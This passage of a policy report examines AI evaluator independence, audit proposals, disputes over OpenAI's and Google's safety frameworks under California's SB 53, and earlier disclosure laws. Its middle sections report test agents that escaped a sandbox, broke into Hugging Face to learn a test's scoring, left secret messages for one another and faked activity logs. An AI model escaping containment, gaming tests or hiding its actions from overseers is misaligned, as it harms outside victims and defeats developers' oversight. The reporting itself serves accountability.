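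A customer could not have discovered this, because the released model has its filters on. The figure therefore indicates how much depends on the filters and the other limits around the model, not how often customers will see such attacks. A legislator could use it to ask OpenAI a precise question about those protections. The institute has also tested other companies' models. In its July card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic mentions the institute's tests of that model's hacking abilities on simulated networks.

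### Who grants access, who pays and who can stop publication

These checks were possible because developers agreed to them. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports since March 2023. METR produced 12 in partnership with the developer and the other three, on models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, without the companies' involvement. METR does not accept payment for this work, but companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to their models and let it use them for free.

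An evaluator that refuses payment has one less reason to please a developer. Dependence on access may be a bigger problem, because an evaluator that offends a company could lose the chance to test its next model. METR publicly criticized Anthropic in May and still tested Opus 5.5 in September, which is some evidence that a developer will tolerate an unwelcome finding.

Anthropic and OpenAI had different rights over what METR published about their models. For Opus 5.5, METR drafted its summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text, which appeared in Anthropic's system card. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post.

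METR says OpenAI was supposed to check only for confidential information, and that OpenAI's review changed none of METR's conclusions. But that limit was only an informal understanding. OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on unpublished information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR still supports the arrangement as a way to try out methods before anyone adds formal rules.

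That warning matters even to readers who trust METR completely. They can see the reports that companies approved, but they might not know about one that a company blocked. If Northfield AI allowed five evaluations and blocked publication of two, outsiders might see three reassuring reports and assume there were no others.

Another, smaller risk is that readers will think a check covered more than it did. In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic says outside testing was consistent with its decision that the model had not reached the company's threshold for AI research. METR says its tests were not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold. Both statements can be true, but someone who read only the first might think METR had certified the decision.

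### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for audits of frontier developers, so that outsiders can see at once how far to trust an audit. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the higher levels, they rely less on the company's word and examine the whole organisation.

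- **Level 1** matches the best of current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the minimum for all frontier AI.
- **Level 2** gives auditors more unpublished information and a wider view of the company's risks. They recommend it as the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- **Level 3** would take still less on trust, but the methods to do it do not yet exist.
- **Level 4** would let auditors rule out any significant deception by the company, and it too is not yet possible.

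The levels would have made METR's position on GPT-5.6 Sol easier to understand, because readers who saw a low level on the cover would have known that the conclusion depended partly on OpenAI's own answers and scores. Under this scale, even a Level 2 auditor could not rule out that a determined company had fooled it, which limits what current audits can confirm.

Auditors would have to verify a developer's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. These checks could support all three kinds of objection.

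Brundage and colleagues also propose rules to protect auditors' independence. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, and people would have to wait before moving between an audit firm and a developer. Standard contracts would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. Companies could correct factual errors in a draft but not influence its conclusions, a narrower right than OpenAI had over METR's post. A separate body would supervise the auditors, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board supervises financial auditors in the United States.

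They also want audit findings to expire. An auditor would list the conditions under which a conclusion holds, and the conclusion would lapse when those conditions changed. This would help a journalist judge whether an audit from March still applies to a model that the company has updated six times since.

Many of the proposal's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models or might gain business from audits, including METR and Apollo Research. Their interest is a reason to ask for evidence that such audits catch real problems, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong. METR's reviews provide a little evidence, but they are too few and depend too much on companies' cooperation to show what would happen when a developer had something to hide.

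### Whether outsiders would see the results

New laws and pledges could make such checks more common. Illinois's annual third-party audits, which begin in 2028, will bring the biggest change because developers will no longer be able to refuse a check altogether. But a duty to undergo an audit does not by itself require a developer to publish what the auditor found. If the public learned only that an audit had taken place, the biologist could object when a company missed one, but she would know no more about the company's tests for novel weapons. She might have the independent evidence she now lacks if she could read about the audit's scope and methods and the auditor's main criticisms.

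Official recognition of independent assessors under California's SB 813 could help outsiders distinguish a serious assessor from a consultant friendly to the developer, but it would not by itself let them read the assessment. Newsom's November recommendations have a similar limit, since they would send unredacted findings to regulators.

Another California bill, AB 1405, addresses the quality of auditors. As introduced in 2025, it would have AI auditors enrol with the state and would let people report auditor misconduct. Outsiders could then complain about careless audits as well as careless developers, but only if they could learn enough about an audit to tell that it was careless.

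Developers have also voluntarily promised more access. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding third-party evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match this, according to the news agency ANI. Evaluators who work inside a company could see unreleased models, failed tests and arguments among staff, which METR could not have found by using Opus 5.5 for ten days. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's pledge, too soon to fairly test the new arrangement.

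Embedded evaluators would help outsiders most if they could publish their conclusions without the company's permission. METR has proposed that developers work with it to produce public evidence on three subjects: what their internal incidents reveal about their models, whether an AI agent inside the company could do serious harm without anyone noticing, and how far AI is speeding up the company's research. Evaluators could report on all three without revealing how to build the model. But a company that controlled the text could remove an embarrassing answer, and it could withdraw a voluntary invitation after a bad report.

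On 29 September, President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) describes commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. A candid auditor might still persuade a company's directors to fix a dangerous weakness. But if only the directors saw the findings, a watchdog group would have no new evidence to cite, and the public would again have to take the company's word that it had heeded the auditor.

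## Objections and incidents in 2026

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software, on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. Within days, a watchdog group accused the company of breaking the law, using documents OpenAI had published. Over the following months, AI agents from several developers got into outside organisations' computers, and the public learned about it from victims, reporters and the developers' announcements.

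### The accusation over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) classifies a model as "High" in cybersecurity if the model removes the bottlenecks that limit large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model the company had rated High. The rating was a precaution, since OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was High but could not rule it out after the model passed all three tests the company uses as warning signs, according to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026).

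The Midas Project, a nonprofit that logs edits to AI companies' policies, checked what OpenAI's framework required for a model rated High. The requirements included safeguards against misalignment, meant to catch a model that deceives its developer, hides its abilities or sabotages safety research. The group saw no sign that OpenAI had put these safeguards in place. It argued that the company had therefore violated SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, described the case as a possible first test of the law.

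OpenAI answered that it was confident it had complied. It said its framework's wording was ambiguous, and that a model rated High in cybersecurity needed these safeguards only if it also had "long-range autonomy", by which it means the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without a human directing them. It did not believe GPT-5.3-Codex could do that.

### What the framework required

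Four passages in OpenAI's documents bear on the dispute.

| Passage | What OpenAI wrote | Whom it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Framework, safeguards for a model rated High in cybersecurity | It requires High-standard safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" | The Midas Project |
| Framework, risks of such a model | A model that could bypass OpenAI's technical controls is a danger "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy | OpenAI |
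| Framework, separate entry on long-range autonomy | It requires a misalignment safeguards report if a model is High or Critical in any tracked area | Either side |
| System card, note on the framework | The wording is ambiguous, and the safeguards are necessary only alongside long-range autonomy | OpenAI |

The Midas Project has the better argument about the text. OpenAI listed the required safeguards in a separate column, where it limited one to "external deployment" and another to "large-scale internal deployment". It could have added autonomy as a condition there, but didn't.

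OpenAI's reading would also make the rule partly redundant, because the separate entry on long-range autonomy already covers a High model that has this ability. The overlap isn't complete, since that entry calls for a report, which OpenAI described only as a "potential response".

In OpenAI's favour, the same row of the framework gives the reason a model that is good at hacking needs these safeguards, and that reason depends on autonomy. Someone who interprets a rule by its purpose could reasonably conclude that a model without autonomy does not pose the danger the safeguards are meant to address.

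*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a blog post from April 2025, came close to the Midas Project's view ten months before anyone had a reason to argue about the framework's wording. It lists misalignment safeguards among the consequences of a High cybersecurity rating but adds the word "probably", so the wording was a little unclear even to a careful reader. But Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, two commentators cited in Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which gives the Midas Project's side, thought the rule was clear, as did Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode.

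OpenAI explained its narrower reading in a note in the system card, so outsiders learned of it on the day the company released the model. The Midas Project argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it first. The company called this reading its "intended meaning" and promised to make it more explicit in later versions of the framework. If the note had counted as a material modification, SB 53 would have required OpenAI to publish a revised framework with a justification.

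### What the Midas Project could prove

The group did not need a leak to argue that the required safeguards were missing, because OpenAI had disclosed the main fact itself. An outsider who alleges a breach usually needs a fact that the developer would prefer to hide. OpenAI wrote in the card that it monitored its staff's use of Codex models asynchronously, so the checks did not stop a model as it acted. It conceded that this monitoring would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal use.

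Proof that the model had long-range autonomy would have defeated OpenAI's defence even on the company's own reading, but the objector could not provide it. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust tests or thresholds for this ability. It relied instead on substitutes, such as the public test TerminalBench, and on internal experts' judgement, so outsiders had no score for long-range autonomy to dispute.

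The evidence in the card was mixed. Testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model make new findings after tens of hours of analysis. In one simulated network, it found a key in a log and used it to delete the security alerts that its own intrusion had triggered. But Irregular, an outside security firm, found that the model solved none of a set of challenges designed to test the planning of multi-stage attacks. When it abandoned one of the firm's other challenges, it had often given up or asked for hints, contrary to its instructions.

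OpenAI rated the model High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level of capability, but it was not as cautious about autonomy, though it lacked a good test for that too. The company could answer that its monitoring suggested the model had little tendency towards misalignment. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found low but nonzero rates of covert deception. An outsider could still object that a safeguard is inadequate if it depends on an ability the developer can't measure.

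A developer has a commercial reason to settle such doubts in its own favour. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original safety policy, as saying that the policy created an "enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under that pressure. Nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether similar pressure affected its decision about GPT-5.3-Codex.

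The Midas Project also didn't know how widely OpenAI's staff used the model. The framework requires the safeguards for "large-scale" internal deployment, but OpenAI did not define "large-scale" or publish the number of users. If the company had argued that its internal use was small, the group would have had no figures to dispute that.

### The attorney general's response

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, did not say publicly whether OpenAI had broken the law. His office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing AI transparency and safety laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The office was building up its expertise at the time, and Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale*, citing a Reuters interview with Bonta, describes a new AI oversight programme. It also reports that state officials had told OpenAI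 they were still watching how the company ensured the safety of its products.

The California Department of Justice's October press release, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), described the office's AI work. It mentioned an investigation of sexual images made with xAI's Grok and the office's inquiry into Hugging Face, but not GPT-5.3-Codex. Outsiders can't tell whether Bonta looked into the accusation and found no violation, or never looked into it.

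Without a public decision, the meaning of the rule remains unsettled. Other developers do not know whether they can rely on an explanation they publish alongside a release, and watchdog groups do not know how the state interprets an ambiguous promise. Gallagher notes that no independent body exists to resolve such a dispute before a company releases a model.

### Similar disputes with Google and xAI

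The Midas Project challenged Google the same month. On 12 February, Google released an updated "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3 that scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised in its framework to conduct new evaluations when an update materially increases performance, and the group asked whether Google had published any.

A Google spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older model, so the existing evaluations applied, and later said the company had run further safety evaluations. A week after the Deep Think release, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. The Midas Project inferred that people had been using an unannounced new model during that week. This is plausible, but a mode that spends longer on each question can also score much higher without a new model. The group had Google's published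 promise and a public score, but only Google knew which model had produced the score.

An earlier case involving xAI shows that even a numerical commitment can be open to dispute. In August 2025, xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a particular honesty test. A week later it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that lied 71.9 percent of the time on that test. According to Gallagher, the company said the limit did not apply to a coding model. xAI removed the numerical limit in June 2026, so critics could not make the same objection to its later models.

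### The attack on Hugging Face and other intrusions

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model in an environment it believed was sealed. It had reduced the models' usual safeguards for the test. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados tras el incidente* (2026), the models found an unknown flaw in a server that passed software packages into the environment and used it to reach the internet. They then used stolen credentials and further flaws to get into Hugging Face, looking for information that would help them cheat on the test.

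OpenAI's August technical report dated the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI told the public the next day. Bonta stresses in cash.ch's *Kalifornien verklagt OpenAI wegen Hacking-Attacken* that the victim noticed the attack before the developer did.

Other cases followed within days. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that Anthropic said its Claude models had broken into three outside organisations. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic disclosed these breaches on 30 July and that they dated back to April. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta also disclosed a breakout. By November, cash.ch had reported that Google's AI had also entered other companies' systems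 during tests.

Two more cases involved OpenAI. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that in September Reuters linked the company to agents that had hijacked a German website in May. Later that month, OpenAI disclosed that it had reviewed its models' behaviour and found that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

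In the table, "by" gives the latest possible date.

| Developer and target | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the public knew | Who spoke first | Reportable under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | By 30 July | 30 July | Anthropic | Reportedly not |
| OpenAI, a German website | May | Unclear | 4 September | Reuters | Reportedly not |
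| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July, after seeing irregular activity in May | 16 July (the attack), 21 July (OpenAI's role) | Hugging Face | No, said a state official |
| OpenAI, US government websites | Summer | By late September | Late September | OpenAI | Unclear |
| Meta, outside organisations | By early August | By early August | Late July or early August | Meta | Reportedly not |
| Google, other companies | By November | By November | By November | Unclear | Unclear |

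Hugging Face announced the attack quickly but did not identify OpenAI's models as responsible in its first disclosure. A victim may be able to detect a break-in without being able to tell whose model did it. To find that out, the public needed OpenAI's cooperation or an official with the power to demand its records.

In the German case, nobody involved made an announcement, and about four months passed between the hijacking and the Reuters report. The Anthropic breaches also stayed out of public view for up to about three months, although the company may not have known about them for all that time. Anthropic and Meta made their disclosures so soon after OpenAI's that the Hugging Face attack probably prompted them, but the companies might have disclosed the incidents anyway.

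### Why California's reporting duty did not apply

At an Assembly hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Most of SB 53's definitions of a reportable incident require physical harm or catastrophic damage. Mission Local, which reported his remarks, found that the law had not covered the Anthropic, Meta or German cases either. A spokesperson for the office said that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

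Snow's conclusion can be challenged because developers must report deception by a model even if nobody is hurt. Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the attack, and METR found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. SB 53 exempts deception in a test designed to elicit it, but OpenAI had designed this test to measure hacking. A lawyer would still have to show that the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk.

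METR and Redwood published their findings on 26 August, more than two weeks after Snow spoke. He may have had private information from OpenAI. But people outside the government could not judge his conclusion on the day of the hearing. They could do so later only because OpenAI had let investigators in.

The law's narrowness was partly deliberate. Lawmakers weakened the bill's duty to report hacking so that it applied only when physical harm occurred, according to San Francisco Public Press. New York's bill at the time required a report even when serious harm was only possible. Such a test would have given Snow more reason to demand a report on Hugging Face, though officials would have had to decide how serious the danger was.

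Even a reportable incident would not have become public through SB 53, because the state keeps the reports confidential. California officials might have learned of OpenAI's role earlier and warned other companies, but journalists would still have depended on Hugging Face or OpenAI for information.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack and contained several ways to trigger state action. He has an interest in saying so, as the author of a vetoed bill and a candidate for Congress, and the bill's audits and other safeguards were never tested in practice. Newsom's spokesperson replied that the governor had signed SB 53 and that it was designed to be updated.

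Wiener also joined legislators from New York and Illinois in asking developers to agree on a safe pace of development. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that the companies would negotiate the pact together and that third parties would verify it. Each of the three had written one of the state transparency laws, so the appeal suggests they did not think those laws were enough.

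In August, OpenAI proposed changing SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development. The monitoring proposal addresses what happened at Hugging Face, but it might not cover agents that hijacked a website without exposing confidential information. Monitoring would help outsiders only if the law also required the company to report what it found.

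Reports differ on how far OpenAI had changed its position. Constantin writes that the company had once fought the law. Diario TI reports more cautiously that OpenAI's 2025 letter to Newsom warned about the cost of differing state rules but did not mention SB 53. OpenAI had clearly opposed SB 1047. It is safer to say that the company had become more supportive of state regulation than to say that it had reversed a formal position on SB 53.

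The November Carnegie Endowment report that Ziosi co-wrote also concludes that California needs to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Its contributors are generally sympathetic to SB 53, so their doubts about the law's incident reporting carry some weight.

### Whether OpenAI owed a report in Europe

OpenAI has signed the EU's Code of Practice, under which developers report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models to the AI Office within five days. If OpenAI first learned of its role in the attack on 20 July, a report would have been due by 25 July.

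Whether the duty applied is less clear, because the AI Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market. One of the two models was an unreleased prototype, but OpenAI had recently released the other, GPT-5.6 Sol. The AI Office could argue that a breach involving a model on the market is reportable even if it happened during an internal test. OpenAI could answer that customers were not using the version and setup that caused the breach.

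The AI Office could not yet enforce these duties in July, and it would have kept any report confidential. Outsiders could not check whether OpenAI had met the deadline unless the office or the company disclosed that OpenAI had filed a report.

### The inquiries and what prompted them

METR and Redwood gave the best public account of what the agents did. About 1,200 agents found an unauthorised message board inside OpenAI's systems, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked, a slightly different goal from stealing the answers.

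OpenAI had set the limits of the investigation. The investigators could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked, how serious its security failures were, or how well it had investigated and fixed them. Mission Local quotes Calvin's complaint that it was still unclear what OpenAI knew and when. Outsiders could use the report to describe the agents' behaviour, but it gave them much less evidence for arguing that the company had ignored a warning.

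Bonta had the power to ask about those omitted subjects. He opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September, and on 1 October his office announced a subpoena that also covered other incidents and risks. The office invited anyone with information about similar incidents to come forward. The public did not learn what OpenAI had told him until he sued in November. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports his claim that the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped before the attack. OpenAI replied that he was singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

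The court orders Bonta is seeking would force OpenAI to use monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The February dispute also centred on monitoring, when OpenAI's checks on internal use could not stop a model as it acted. OpenAI had already changed its approach for its later model Astra, describing monitors that covered the model's training and evaluation and triggered a security response to interrupt risky behaviour.

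Attorneys general from 15 states, led by Iowa's Brenna Bird, also asked OpenAI for information about the Hugging Face attack, according to CNA's *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*. According to Axios, members of Congress demanded records with little success, and Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the breach.

A senior official confirmed on 30 September that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI labs for dangers to consumers. A Reuters report carried by CNA calls the investigation the first official US enforcement action to examine rogue agents. Axios reported that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. If so, the disclosure could not have prompted the investigation, though it may have widened it.

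The inquiries into the breach followed Hugging Face's announcement and OpenAI's admission. None appears to have begun with someone reading a safety framework or transparency report.

### The framework after the attack

Once the attack was public, critics returned to OpenAI's framework. Under it, a model counts as "Critical" in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target when given only a general goal. If OpenAI has not yet specified adequate safeguards for a Critical model, the framework requires it to halt further development.

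Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean...*, reports that Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought the models had met this definition on a plain reading but acknowledged that the phrase about severity levels left room for dispute. But that phrase appears only in the first test, so it would not help OpenAI under the second. An outsider would still need to know how well defended Hugging Face was, how novel the attack was and what instructions the agents had received.

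OpenAI promised a technical report instead of answering Nolan's questions about whether the models were Critical. In an August post, it said that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its research environments. That was a substantial step, but the pause was temporary and covered only one kind of training, so it fell short of halting development until the company had specified Critical safeguards.

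The attack also revived the February argument. OpenAI had said that GPT-5.3-Codex did not need misalignment safeguards because it lacked long-range autonomy. The agents in July reportedly worked on their own for days, so Johnston asked where the safeguards were now. His question was a good one, but it concerned newer models, whose behaviour does not prove that OpenAI had misjudged GPT-5.3-Codex in February.

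### How much the published documents contributed

The published documents helped critics. The framework allowed the Midas Project to complain in February that OpenAI had broken a promise, not just that its monitoring was weak. Without the system card, the group would have needed an insider to confirm that the monitoring fell short. In July, critics used the framework to ask OpenAI a precise question about whether it had to stop development. In his suit, Bonta also accuses the company of failing to follow its own policies.

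SB 53 was only partly responsible for this. OpenAI published the disputed version of its framework in April 2025, months before Newsom signed the law, and it was already publishing system cards. The law's main contribution was to make a broken promise a possible legal violation. This let Johnston allege that OpenAI had broken the law, though no official publicly took up his accusation.

The facts that led to official action came from sources other than the mandatory public documents, none of which is known to have first revealed any of the intrusions in the table. Hugging Face detected the attack on its own systems, Reuters uncovered the German case, and developers disclosed several others. Some of the details Bonta needed about warning signs came from an investigation with legal powers. In 2026, the published promises were therefore more useful for judging a developer after an incident than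 for discovering one.

These cases are a poor sample of what happens inside AI companies, because outsiders can count only the incidents that become public. Bonta refers to 80 known incidents at OpenAI, while the table lists three. OpenAI may have described some of the others in its published findings, and many may have been minor, but a critic who knew about only three would have a very incomplete picture. Leaving out the other cases could also make a company look worse than it is, if its staff stopped most incidents before they did harm.

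A transparency law can also prevent trouble without a public dispute or incident. For example, a company might delay a release after someone on its legal team points out that it would violate the company's framework. To measure this effect, researchers would need to know what the company would have done without the law, which they can't learn from a list of public controversies.

The cases are also unusually similar, since most involved agents that reached other organizations' computer systems during testing. A company like Hugging Face has engineers watching its servers and a reason to announce an attack. But if a model secretly corrupted its developer's safety research, or helped someone with a missing step in making a poison, there might be no outside victim able to notice until much later.

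## What earlier disclosure laws achieved

The frontier AI laws are too new for anyone to measure how much harm they prevent. Researchers have had years to study older disclosure laws on pollution, restaurant hygiene and hiring software, and could sometimes compare places with and without such a law. Some of these laws have a better reputation than the evidence supports, but their successes and failures suggest what outsiders need besides a published document.

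### Two theories of disclosure

In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil argued that disclosure works when it becomes part of decisions people already make. A diner sees a hygiene grade in a restaurant's window while choosing where to eat, and goes elsewhere if the grade is poor. The owner loses customers, realises why and cleans the kitchen. If diners never see the grade, or the owner never connects it with the lost customers, it has no effect. Fung, Graham and Weil studied 18 disclosure policies and, according to Shen and colleagues, found that such policies often fail because the information is poor or companies find loopholes.

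Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider are more pessimistic, calling mandated disclosure a "spectacular failure" because most people neither understand nor use the flood of information it produces. They mainly criticize documents written for ordinary consumers, such as loan terms. Few consumers will read a long system card either, but a biologist or a watchdog group might. The argument therefore has less force against documents with expert readers, although those readers still have to persuade someone to act.

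### Factories that report their own pollution

The US Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory in 1986, after the chemical disaster at Bhopal in India. Like AI system cards, it relies on self-reporting. Manufacturers above a certain size must estimate how much of each listed chemical they release every year, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures for each plant.

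Fung and O'Rourke report in *Reinventing Environmental Regulation from the Grassroots Up* that releases and transfers of the listed chemicals fell by more than 45 percent between 1988 and 1995. Releases were also 21 percent lower in 2022 than in 2013, according to EPA (2024) figures.

Environmental groups used the Toxics Release Inventory to compare similar plants, check reported emissions against permits and publicise the worst polluters. Fung and O'Rourke argue that this pressure on the worst performers drove much of the decline in emissions, because companies feared public disapproval more than official penalties. The groups could rank plants because every plant reported in pounds of the same chemicals. Critics have no common unit for comparing Northfield AI's safeguards with a rival's.

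How much disclosure contributed to the decline is much less certain. Fung and O'Rourke concede that other laws covered many of the same chemicals and that some reductions were "phantom", as when companies reclassified recycling without releasing any less. *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, a working paper comparing petroleum refineries in states with stricter and looser rules, attributes much of their improvement to conventional limits on other pollutants. To the extent that the inventory helped, it was most probably because state and local governments used the figures. The paper covers only one industry, but it suggests that a transparency law may achieve more by informing officials than by embarrassing companies.

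Researchers could also test some of the reports against independent measurements. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the air emissions that plants reported with the concentrations that EPA monitors recorded. When plants reported large drops, the monitors did not always show similar ones.

They then checked the first digits of the numbers against Benford's law, the tendency in many natural data sets for far more numbers to begin with 1 than with 9. The plants' figures for lead and nitric acid did not follow this pattern, which suggests that the estimates were inaccurate, though not that anyone lied. It was possible to challenge the figures' accuracy because the government was already measuring the same air, but nobody has an equivalent monitor for a model's ability to help with weapons.

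Reporting thresholds also distorted the statistics. Suppose a plant must report only if it uses at least 10,000 pounds of a chemical. If it cuts its use from 10,100 pounds to 9,900, it can stop reporting, and all its remaining releases disappear from the data. Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know?*, estimated that such non-reporting could explain up to 40 percent of the apparent decline in releases in Massachusetts. Sorting plants into four groups from cleanest to dirtiest without allowing for non-reporting could put up to 45 percent of them in the wrong group. California's computing threshold could mislead readers similarly if developers trained capable models with computing power just below it.

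A company's disclosures can be wrong even when they make it look bad. Boeing told the EPA that its plant in Portland, Oregon, had released 1,954 pounds of chromium compounds into the air in 2016, up from 164 pounds the year before, and then reported 5,556 pounds for 2017. Some chromium compounds cause cancer. ProPublica investigated the apparent public health disaster and found that Boeing had counted as released chromium that stayed on its aircraft or in its filters.

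EPA staff contact plants that report the largest changes, and they had asked Boeing about its figures. The company told them the data were accurate, and the agency apparently did not pursue it further. ProPublica's reporter found the error because Oregon's regulator required companies to show their calculations and had checked Boeing's. When the reporters asked other high-risk plants to confirm their figures, 29 percent of the 109 companies that replied noted errors. A watchdog group that relies on a developer's damaging admission should therefore ask the developer to confirm it before going public.

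The evidence most relevant to safety frameworks comes from 14 US states that in the 1990s required plants to review their processes and write their own goals and procedures for reducing toxic risks. *Are management-based regulations effective?* used data on about 31,000 plants and found that these rules measurably improved environmental performance. A duty to plan can thus change what a company does even when the company writes the plan. However, the researcher relied on plants' own reports to the Toxics Release Inventory to measure releases, so reporting errors could have affected the result.

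### Restaurant grades and the dispute over Los Angeles

Los Angeles County began grading restaurants on hygiene in January 1998. County inspectors, rather than the restaurants themselves, scored each kitchen, and the restaurant displayed the resulting letter grade on a card. Some cities in the county made display compulsory later than others.

In 2003 the economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported that after Los Angeles restaurants began posting hygiene grades, inspection scores rose, diners responded to the grades, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20 percent. They compared Los Angeles with the rest of California from 1995 to 1999. As a simplified example, if admissions had fallen by 30 percent in Los Angeles and 10 percent elsewhere, they would have attributed the 20-point difference to the grades. They also compared admissions for other digestive illnesses,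 in case people were simply going to hospital less.

This result influenced both scholarship and policy debates. Fung, Graham and Weil treated the Los Angeles grades as a model of good disclosure, and even Ben-Shahar and Schneider once cited them as an effective simplification, though they later expressed doubts. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found that officials or commentators had cited the fall in illness in 61 percent of the debates they identified about adopting grades elsewhere.

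Ho and colleagues reproduced the original result and extended the hospital data to cover 1983 to 2009. The longer record showed that one of the state's largest salmonella outbreaks had struck Southern California before the grades began. As the outbreak subsided, admissions fell sharply across the region. When they applied Jin and Leslie's method to Southern Californian counties that had never changed their grading, Ho and colleagues found almost the same apparent effect.

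Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply under the same title, defended their conclusion that admissions had fallen in Los Angeles relative to the rest of California. But they acknowledged that the decline relative to the rest of Southern California was not statistically significant. The second comparison is more convincing because those counties had been through the same outbreak.

The challenge leaves open the possibility that grades affect illness. In a working-paper version, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader explain that a few outbreaks account for most hospital admissions, so even better study designs could miss a substantial effect. They did not re-examine the findings that restaurants improved their scores and diners took notice.

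Inspectors' data have weaknesses too. The Transparency Policy Project notes evidence of inspectors becoming more lenient, grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scores in New York. *Fudging the Nudge*, which draws on more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions, also found problems in how governments designed and ran grading. If a government graded AI models, developers and customers would need to know that two testers would give the same model the same grade.

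There is better evidence that it matters where information appears. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that when the review site Yelp posted San Francisco's restaurant hygiene scores, purchase intentions fell by 12 percent for low-scoring restaurants relative to higher-scoring ones. A prominent alert on the worst restaurants' pages reduced purchase intentions by a further 9 percent, and restaurants with an alert became less likely to receive a second one. This supports Fung, Graham and Weil's theory, since customers saw the scores while deciding where to eat.

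### Hiring software and the meaning of a missing audit

New York City's Local Law 144 covers employers that use certain software to score or rank job applicants. They must have an independent party audit it every year, publish the results, and tell applicants about the software. The law took effect in July 2023.

Auditors calculate an impact ratio for each racial group and sex. If the software selects 50 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the ratio for women is 30 ÷ 50, or 0.6. Under a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate possible discrimination. The city requires employers to publish the ratio, but it doesn't forbid a low one.

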